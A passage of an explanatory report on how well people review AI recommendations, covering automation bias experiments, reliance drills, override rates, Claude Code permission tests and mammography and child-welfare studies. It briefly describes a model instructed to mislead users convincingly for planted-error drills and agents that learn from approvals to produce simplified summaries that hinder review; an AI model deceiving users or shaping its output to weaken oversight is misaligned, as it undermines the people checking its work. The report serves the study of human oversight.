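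| The most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus, or there was no bonus | No meaningful effect |

The correction requirement probably reduced flagging because it added work to only one of the two answers. Someone who half suspects that 533 is wrong can click "correct" and move on, but to click "incorrect" they must also find the right cell, check it against the rules and type the value. Survey researchers know that people who notice that one answer brings follow-up questions tend to give the other. An official who must write a new decision after every rejection has an even stronger reason to accept.

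Beck and colleagues present this result as a warning, but the requirement did not make participants less accurate overall. They handled 68% of the figures correctly with it and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy stays level if the false override rate falls by four percentage points for every three-point fall in the catch rate. In 1,000 benefit claims with 100 errors, the same changes in those rates would let 3 more errors through and prevent 36 false overrides.

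Extra work on rejections might therefore reduce the office's total errors. But it is crude because it discourages sound doubts about the warehouse worker's refusal as much as unfounded ones. The participants' false overrides may also have been unusual. On one table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly, because doing so required knowing two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Officials who know their rules should make fewer such mistakes.

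If the office wants to hear about officials' doubts, it can separate flagging a claim from correcting it, as Beck and colleagues suggest. One official flags the claim with a line of explanation, and a colleague works out the right decision. This takes a lot of staff time because the colleague has to read the file again. A quicker option would be to make the two choices equally laborious, for example by having the software draft both a payment and a refusal and asking for one line of reasons either way. Beck and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

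Knowing the rules seemed to matter much more than any of the three manipulations. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the definitions. The experiment used few examples of each type of error, so part of the gap may come from the particular tables.

Participants who had expressed less favourable views of AI a week earlier also caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They rejected more correct figures too, but this reduced their accuracy only a little because more than half the figures were wrong. At the benefit office, where 90% of recommendations are right, choosing the most sceptical officials as reviewers could easily add errors.

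The first three figures had no effect, which is harder to interpret. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths first. Three figures may be too few to leave a lasting impression, or Beck's participants may have judged each table separately.

### Targets, bonuses and accountability

The £0.75 bonus may have failed because it was small and 90% of participants could not win it. Participants may also have been trying hard already and been unable to do better. In that case a larger bonus wouldn't have helped either, just as it wouldn't help an official who doesn't know the rule on back pay.

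A badly designed target can do more damage. Suppose a fifth of claims involve a dispute and take 30 minutes each, while the rest take five. An official can then close about 48 claims in an eight-hour day, so a target of 40 normally leaves time to spare. On a day when half the claims are disputed, the same official can close only about 27, and can reach 40 only by cutting the checks short. The office could avoid this by giving disputed claims more weight in the count or by dropping the target.

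Managers might instead hold officials personally accountable for their decisions. Goddard and colleagues considered accountability a remedy for automation bias, but Kupfer and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on checking. Romeo and Conti agree with Kupfer and colleagues, citing a review in which Lyell and Coiera consider accountability ineffective by itself, and recommend making checking less demanding instead.

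Officials' reviews probably also depend on which decisions they have to explain. If the supervisor asks only about overrides, officials are safest accepting every recommendation, whereas if the supervisor asks only about errors that got through, they are safest rejecting anything doubtful. It would be fairer to pick a few accepted and a few rejected claims at random each month and ask the official to explain both, though this too needs testing.

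### Time pressure and rare errors

Cao and colleagues found that people followed an AI's suggestion more when they had less time after seeing it. They also varied how long their 40 participants could look at the problem before the suggestion appeared. According to Romeo and Conti, looking longer made people trust their own judgment more. The effects depended on the task, and people solving spatial puzzles resisted the suggestions better even when rushed.

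This suggests that the benefit office should protect officials' time both before and after they see the recommendation. When the queue grows, officials tend to rush every claim, including the disputed ones, where they most need to open the file. The manager could instead postpone some disputed claims to the next day and tell officials to keep the full 30 minutes for the remaining disputed claims. Claimants would wait longer for their money, so this can only be temporary.

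In Beck and colleagues' statistical analysis, participants who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. But participants chose their own pace, so the result may reflect the kind of person who works slowly rather than the effect of extra time.

Another problem is that even reviewers with a full day for unhurried checking rarely see errors when the system is good. An official who handles 48 claims a day will meet about five errors if the system is wrong on 10% of claims, but only one every two days if it is wrong on 1%. At the lower rate, an official who catches 40% of errors would find about one per working week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists rare events among the cases where oversight matters most and automation leaves people least prepared. Jeremy Wolfe has similarly warned that readers are more likely to miss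 cancers when cancer is less common.

Errors are probably hardest to catch when they are rare and the system gives no sign of them. Romeo and Conti report that in visual search experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. An official will likewise find it harder to spot two missing weeks of wages that the system didn't flag than a wrong reason for refusal shown on the screen.

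The office can make errors more common in the work officials see by having them review only disputed claims. In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 10% of all claims but 30% of disputed ones, so officials would see an error in about every third claim instead of every tenth. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, this would raise officials' catch rate as well as save time. The office would still have to check a sample of the other 800 claims, which contain 40 errors.

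### Explanations and evidence on the screen

An explanation may not help an official with little time decide whether to trust a system's recommendation. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias.

One reason is that people use the explanation as a shortcut. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some of them heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to cause over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In the warehouse worker's claim, an explanation that quotes the employer's form would likewise draw the official's attention to the form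 and away from the letter.

Changing the length or type of explanation has not reliably solved this. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations added to people's mental load, while Jacobs and colleagues found that overly simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Naiseh and colleagues tested four types of explanation with 41 medical professionals, and none significantly helped them detect wrong recommendations. A summary score can also discourage checking. Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked less when a recruitment dashboard gave one overall match score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse.

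In a more hopeful result, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance among 731 people solving mazes when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This makes sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Tracing a proposed route through a maze is much easier than finding one. Similarly, an official can check the caterer's income in seconds from "€450 + €300 + €1,500 = €2,250, or €750 a month", but not from a paragraph about how the system assesses earnings.

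When the AI is mostly right, adding an explanation to its prediction may help little. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The timing of an explanation also matters. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own judgment.

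The alternative is to make the source documents easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Four of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to reveal the two documents the AI had used, and then chose either to use its verdict or to do more research. Everyone saw the AI's level of certainty, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the level of certainty.

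| | Opened all the evidence | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the level of certainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

People with a written explanation opened the evidence less often, but they did not rely on the AI significantly more or less. The explanations often quoted the documents, so some participants may not have needed to open them. Earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite found that only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. In Warren and colleagues' study, almost everyone opened at least some of the evidence, perhaps because it appeared in the same window and there was little else to do in the task.

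The experiment doesn't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had it. Participants said they used it more than anything else, and those with less trust in the AI used the evidence more. Some found documents more credible simply because they contained statistics.

In the benefit office, a panel of source documents has a further weakness if it shows only what the system used. The warehouse worker's panel would include the form but not the letter on page 40. The screen should therefore also list the documents that the system did not use. The reviewer could then open the letter with one click, and would have a reason to read it because the system had not used it.

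Even a good screen for reviewing a single claim can't reveal a fault that appears only across many claims. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people choosing job applicants showed little bias without AI suggestions, but followed a simulated AI's picks about 90% of the time when it was severely biased. An official who reads one file at a time would have similar difficulty noticing that the system refuses one group's claims too often.

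### A traffic light from three other AI models

Qazi and colleagues tried to help doctors decide where to look by adding a warning for each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues:

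- ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them realistic expectations
- a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused among trained doctors in Qazi's earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The interval is wide, so the true gain could be very small or nearly as large as the earlier drop.

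The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which recommendations to doubt. In the heart-sound experiment, an advertised accuracy of 96% may even have made people doubt themselves. The score also averages all six cases, so part of the gain could come from doctors following sound advice more confidently because the light was green.

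With a traffic light, the reviewer depends on a second automated judgment. Suppose an official rejects 40% of wrong recommendations without a light, but with one rejects 70% of those marked red and 15% of those marked green. If the light marks 80 of 100 wrong recommendations red, the official will catch 59. If it marks only 30 red, the official will catch about 32. At these invented rates, the light lowers the catch rate unless it flags at least about 45% of the errors.

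The second possibility is realistic because AI models can make the same mistakes. If the benefit system overlooks letters deep in a file, three other models that receive only its summary will miss them too. The green light would then make a wrong recommendation look as if three independent reviews supported it. Using models from different families should reduce shared mistakes, but giving them the whole file may matter more.

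People may also follow a confidence signal that is unrelated to the AI's accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty, but participants used its verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

The benefit office should therefore run the light on its 1,000 old claims before showing it to officials, and count how many wrong recommendations get each colour. It should also test officials on errors marked green. If the light is very accurate, it may be more useful for sorting claims than for advising reviewers. The office could send red claims to officials for a full decision and check only a sample of the green ones.

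### Keeping the skill to decide without AI

Reviewing AI recommendations for months may weaken the knowledge that reviewers rely on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they started using AI in other colonoscopies. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is a relative decline of about a fifth.

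The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point to Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Sánchez sees the result as a reason for further research and concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

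A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
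| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group's apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps after the AI period than before, five found more and two stayed about the same.

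Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. Budzyń's team measured unaided work while the doctors still used AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after the doctors had stopped using AI. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose much skill. And some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes a modest change hard to detect.

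The benefit office's situation is closer to the one in Budzyń's study, because the office will keep its system. Its officials would use the system every day and decide a claim without it only occasionally, so even a temporary loss of skill would matter for as long as the system remained in use. But neither study measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

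A better AI could compensate for some loss of skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre notes that AI still finds more cancers overall, so some people may not mind if doctors find fewer alone. The same expert adds that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a large scale. Whether the loss of skill matters to the office depends on whether it relies on officials to catch errors. If it does, it needs to know that they can still decide claims on their own.

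Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Deciding one claim a day without AI, at 30 minutes each, would take about 6% of an official's time and give the office an up-to-date measure of how well officials decide alone. The colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice is enough, so the office would have to monitor the results and adjust the amount.

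### Reviewing an AI agent's work

These problems may become worse when the system is an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself instead of making one recommendation. Suppose an agent at the benefit office reads the file, requests a missing payslip, calculates the award, drafts the letter and orders the payment. If it asks for approval ten times per claim, an official who handles 48 claims a day will face 480 requests, or one a minute. Mitchell and colleagues call the likely result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

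Some researchers argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. In their view, reviewers get less practice, lose track of what the agent has done and start to rely on signs such as fluent writing. However, much of their evidence concerns people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays or code. The Norwegian trial also found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI, so the argument is plausible but goes further than the evidence supports.

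Their paper lists about two dozen possible remedies, some for the developer and some for the organisation that uses the agent. The table applies five of them to the benefit office and adds a difficulty with each.

| Proposal | In the benefit office | A difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide in advance which steps need approval | The agent may read files and request documents, but an official approves every payment and refusal | A mistake in an earlier step, such as writing to the wrong employer, may go unnoticed |
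| Review related steps together | The official sees everything the agent did on a claim at once | A long list invites skimming |
| Put a question before an important approval | Before confirming a refusal, the official answers "what evidence would change your mind?" | Officials may paste in the same answer every time |
| Rotate tasks and enforce breaks | Officials alternate between reviewing the agent's claims and deciding others unaided | The office needs enough staff who can do both |
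| Keep reviewers independent of the output | Nobody reviews claims whose closure counts towards their own bonus | Small offices may have nobody else |

The first proposal would probably help most, because it cuts the 480 requests to about 48 and leaves ten minutes for each. The number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight, since an official who makes 48 careful decisions controls the agent better than one who clicks through 480 requests.

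The question before a refusal reverses Beck and colleagues' correction requirement by adding work to accepting the recommendation. By the same logic, it should make officials accept fewer recommended refusals, including sound ones. An office that considers wrong refusals especially harmful might want that, but other offices should ask a similar question whichever way the official decides.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop that could arise if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review even harder. The office can ask its supplier whether it uses approvals for training and, if so, insist that someone check a sample of them against the full files first.

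Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a many-step plan while an agent carries it out. They also consider the objection that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that no screen can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the job.

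They recommend several remedies together but have not tested the combination. Some may conflict, since rotation gives officials a rest but means they see fewer of the agent's mistakes and learn more slowly how it usually behaves. The office could test one change at a time on a random half of its officials and compare their catch rates and false override rates with the other half's.

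## Testing reviewers and tracking overrides once the system is in use

Officials who did well in a test before launch may review differently after six months of queues and mostly sound recommendations. The benefit office therefore has to measure their reviewing during ordinary work. It doesn't know which of those recommendations are wrong, so it can either plant errors and count how many the officials catch, or take a sample of finished decisions and work out which were right. Checking finished decisions takes longer than planting errors, which gives results the same day, but it covers the errors the system really makes.

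### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI system's output and see whether users notice. It compares these reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Its main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. The table adapts the paper's five steps to the benefit office.

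| Step | Drafting emails to patients | Reviewing benefit claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the error | A small mistake that could affect the patient's health | A refusal that overlooks a dismissal letter, or one that treats the latest payslip as normal income |
| Assess the risk | Most emails aren't urgent, and doctors can suspend the drills when one is | Leave out urgent claims, and let managers suspend the drills |
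| Run the drill | About one draft in 1,000 contains a mistake, and the software stops the doctor from sending it | The software holds the decision, so no letter or payment goes out |
| Look for harm | Make sure doctors haven't become too sceptical of AI | Confirm that the software held the decision, restore the correct recommendation and watch for a rise in false overrides |
| Correct over-reliance | Tell the doctor immediately, and consider a course if many doctors miss errors | Show the official the document that contradicts the recommendation, and retrain those who keep missing errors |

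Choosing the error is probably the hardest step, because everyone will catch a glaring mistake and there may be no one who can catch a very subtle one. An organisation that doesn't know how serious the mistake should be can follow Hunter and colleagues' suggestion to use several, from slight to obvious, and decide whether it can accept the ones people miss.

They also define over-reliance narrowly, as following an AI's advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. By this definition, an official who misses a planted error because they don't know the rule on back pay isn't over-relying. To distinguish such cases from over-reliance, the office again needs a comparison group that decides the same claim with the recommendation hidden.

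A language model can produce the mistakes automatically. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a hidden instruction to mislead the user convincingly. The model then attributed an unusual heart sound to the wrong disorder, although it usually answered correctly without the instruction. This method takes little effort, but mistakes that a model makes on request may not resemble those a benefit system makes by accident. The office could use the 100 real errors it already has from old claims.

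An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it exposes reviewers to false information while they are handling real cases. How risky this is depends on the work. Hunter and colleagues would never allow it in nuclear command and control, where they would confine drills to a separate training environment. A benefit office can reduce the risk by planting an old claim, with the names and dates changed, instead of altering the recommendation on a new one, so that no claimant is waiting for the decision.

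### Doubts about deception, trust and cost

Hunter and colleagues recommend drills as standard practice but raise several problems with them. Staff may become anxious if they think their employer could trick them at any moment. Some may overcorrect and reject sound advice. Others may avoid the drills by switching to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor, which would be serious in an office that holds claimants' bank details.

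Their main remedy is to debrief people after each drill, explaining its purpose and reminding them that the AI is often right. They would begin with a simple warning and send people on a course only if they kept missing errors. If many people miss the same errors, they suggest changing the way decisions are made or, in extreme cases, removing the AI. The office could also tell officials in advance that it runs drills, without revealing when. That would make the deception easier to accept, though it might also make officials more careful than usual.

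Drills also cost money, and Hunter and colleagues accept that drills may not be worth it where over-reliance would do little damage. They propose a trial with at least 150 medical students but report no results. One group would answer questions alone, another would have AI advice, and the third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback afterwards. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills make people rely on AI less when it is wrong, and whether drills lower their overall scores.

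Until someone runs such a trial, drills are easier to justify as measurement than as training. Officials benefit from practice with feedback before they start work, but one planted error a month gives them much less practice than that.

### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have planted fake threats in live screening for years. Security screeners check X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which they almost never see. Software therefore adds a stored image of a threat to the X-ray images of some real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. This is called threat image projection. The screener learns immediately whether they caught the threat, and the airport records their hit rate, the share of projected threats they detect.

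*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport had an average hit rate of 88%. Earlier studies cited in the paper found rates of about 80% and 90%. Under EU rules, many airports take screeners off the job if their hit rate falls below a minimum, until they do more training and pass an image test.

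The rates probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images and, after adjusting for how they chose the sample, estimated that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the software had made the threat seem to pass through another object. In others, a gun lay in plain view on top of a small purse, where an attacker would be unlikely to leave it. Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected into bags.

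Screeners may then learn to spot bad images instead of weapons. A benefit official could similarly recognise a planted claim from an old form or a case number out of sequence. The office should ask a few officials to check its planted claims for such signs before it uses them.

Even so, the hit rate is useful for comparisons. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners with higher hit rates do better in a separate certification test. The records can also show when performance drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security screening research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

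These screeners search images rather than review an AI's recommendations, so their 88% hit rate can't be used to estimate how many errors benefit officials would catch. The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who had every bag opened would score 100%.

### What 18 out of 30 means

Suppose ten officials each face three planted errors and together catch 18 of the 30. Their catch rate is 60%, but they might have done better or worse on another 30 errors. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true catch rates compatible with the result, runs from about 42% to 75%, and would be narrower with more planted errors.

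| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

The manager can conclude from 18 catches out of 30 that officials miss many errors like these. Even if the true catch rate is 75%, one in four such errors gets through. An office that had described its review as a reliable safeguard would have to stop doing so.

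The manager can't yet conclude that review reduces the total number of errors, because the interval includes rates below 45%, the break-even rate for the office in the original example.

The result also doesn't yet show that training worked. If a similar group caught 12 of 30 before training, the catch rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 42.

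The manager can conclude even less about individuals. An official who catches 60% of errors on average will miss all three about 6% of the time. A team of ten such officials has nearly a 50% chance that at least one will miss all three. A manager who orders retraining for anyone who misses all three may therefore be responding only to bad luck.

The interval allows only for chance. If one or two officials or one type of error account for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is greater. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they often seem to be at airports, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise, but it will still overstate how often officials catch real errors.

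The more often the office plants errors, the sooner it gets a useful answer. Ten officials who each handle 48 claims a day together review 480. At one planted error per 1,000 claims, they would need about three months to encounter 30. If 1% of claims contained planted errors, they would need just over six working days, and could reach 400 in about four months. If each planted claim took 30 minutes, the higher rate would use about 3% of the team's time. It would also make errors slightly more common, which may help officials stay alert.

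### What an override rate leaves out

Most offices will find it easier to log overrides than to plant errors. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, and for the official in the original example it is 8.5%. Suppose it falls to about 5.4% over six months. There are at least two possible explanations:

- An update has reduced the system's error rate from 10% to 1%, and officials still reject 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones.
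- The system hasn't changed, but officials read less carefully and now reject only 31% of wrong recommendations and 2.5% of right ones.

The office would make about 56 errors per 1,000 claims in the first case and about 92 in the second, even though the override rate is the same in both.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic suspects that many people approve without reading, but most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

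The rate also depends on what people are reviewing. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may care more about the plan, or they may just have preferences about how to do the work, so a rejected plan doesn't necessarily contain an error.

To test how well people review the commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The dangerous commands never ran, because the researchers changed only the text that testers saw.

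With so many testers, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real use, the checker let 17% through, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The experiment doesn't show the testers' false override rate, which is how often they would have blocked harmless commands.

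### Checking decisions against what happened later

To calculate a catch rate from an override log, the office has to find out which decisions were right, including those where the official agreed with the system. In the original 1,000 claims, the official overrode 85 recommendations and accepted the other 915. A second official decides all 85 overridden claims again, along with a random fifth of the other 915 (183 claims), without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

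Suppose the second official finds that 40 of the 85 overrides were right and 45 were wrong. Of the 183 accepted recommendations checked, 12 were wrong, which suggests about 60 errors among all 915. The estimated catch rate is therefore 40 out of 100, or 40%, and the false override rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. If the office had checked only the overrides, it would have known that just under half were right, but not how many errors reviewers had missed.

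This estimate is uncertain too. Finding 12 errors in 183 claims is consistent with about 35 to 102 errors among the 915, which puts the catch rate between about 28% and 54%. The second official can also make mistakes, so a senior colleague should settle any disagreements.

Appeals are an incomplete substitute for testing reviewers, though they cost the office nothing extra. Many people whose claims are wrongly refused never appeal, and people who are wrongly paid have no reason to.

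Breast screening programmes face a similar problem, although they eventually learn who had cancer. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed the use of an AI system at 12 German screening sites. The system tagged some mammograms as normal. It also showed an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, and the radiologist could then reconsider. The table covers the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the AI.

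| AI output | What radiologists did | Cancers found as a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert after the radiologist saw nothing suspicious | Accepted 1,077 of 2,233 | 204 |
| "Normal" tag | Sent 8,032 of 154,891 for further discussion anyway | 20 |

Radiologists overrode about 400 normal tags for each cancer they found this way. Most of those overrides led only to a discussion among colleagues, though the same ratio would be terrible for benefit claims. Programmes have to decide how much extra work it is worth doing to find one more cancer, and they can't work that out from the override rate.

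Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, but Eisemann and colleagues didn't yet know how many of the women affected had cancer. Finding out would take two to three years of follow-up. Until then, nobody can tell whether the radiologists rejected false alarms or missed cancers that the AI had found.

The Swedish programme gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. It recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI (86 of 1,886). Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 19 of those 86 women (22%) had cancer. According to AuntMinnie, when only one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists who discussed the case recalled 14.2% of women, but only 3.4% of those recalled had cancer.

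The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flag than on a colleague's. If so, some of the 1,800 women they didn't recall may have had cancers that the AI correctly flagged. But the AI may also flag subtler signs that are harder to confirm on a second look. The figures are therefore a reason to follow up the rejected flags, but they don't yet prove that the radiologists relied on the AI too little.

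### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

A fault in a working system sometimes creates a natural test of its reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the most serious reports "mandatory", so staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that some of the data behind the scores had been wrong, often because the software had recorded a zero instead of the actual count.

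De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to staff. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it in error. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those scored too low and around 30% of the rest.

Later outcomes support these decisions. When staff investigated reports in that range, social workers offered services to more than half the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. After the tool was introduced, staff also investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

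This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can correct a system's errors in real work, but it has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured errors against what the tool should have displayed, not against the true danger to a child. Most of the errors were small. Staff were much better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They still investigated most of the reports that wrongly carried the mandatory label, though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

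Staff also seem to have worked around the faulty scores without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. An override log could help reveal such faults if someone reviews it by type of case. If officials at the benefit office suddenly reject 20% of recommendations on irregular earnings instead of 8%, a manager should open those files and check whether the system has changed.

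### Breast screening in Sweden

A much larger study measured the results of a whole screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish trial whose early results Sánchez described. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. They then counted the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years to work out how many the screening had missed.

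| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in detection was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found between screenings was not. The AI was also used to set how many people would read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that high-risk mammograms went to two radiologists and the others to one. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of the AI's help and this division of work.

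The trial did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes radiologists caught, and a change in that number would barely affect the overall detection rate. If the AI marks 80 of 100 cancers, and radiologists confirm 90% of those and find 40% of the 20 it missed, they detect 72 + 8 = 80 cancers. If their catch rate on the missed cancers halves to 20%, they still detect 76. Even in a trial of this size, the 95% interval for detection with AI ran from 76.4% to 84.2%, so a programme that tracked only its overall detection rate might not notice such a drop for years.

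### Why results at work can be better than in experiments

Doctors in the heart-sound experiment did badly when the AI failed. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a claims assessor who approves an AI agent's output fifty times a day would do better. The hotline staff's performance suggests that some reviewers can do better, and De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a possible reason.

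The staff could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records themselves, so, unlike the doctors judging heart sounds, they often had other evidence when the tool was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A mistake could leave a real child in danger, which probably made them more careful than people in an experiment.

Working systems often have other safeguards. In Germany, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgment, and several radiologists discussed suspicious cases before recalling anyone. Experiments usually test one person alone. Most focus on what happens when the AI is wrong, whereas the Swedish trial also counted all the cases where it was right. This difference in what researchers measure explains much of the apparent gap between experiments and real use.

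The results that become public may also be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny County for being open about its fault, and they say such openness is uncommon. Organisations whose reviewers miss most errors have less reason to publish their records, and many won't have checked. Real work may also make reviewing worse, as when Claude Code's permission requests interrupt someone who is trying to finish something else.

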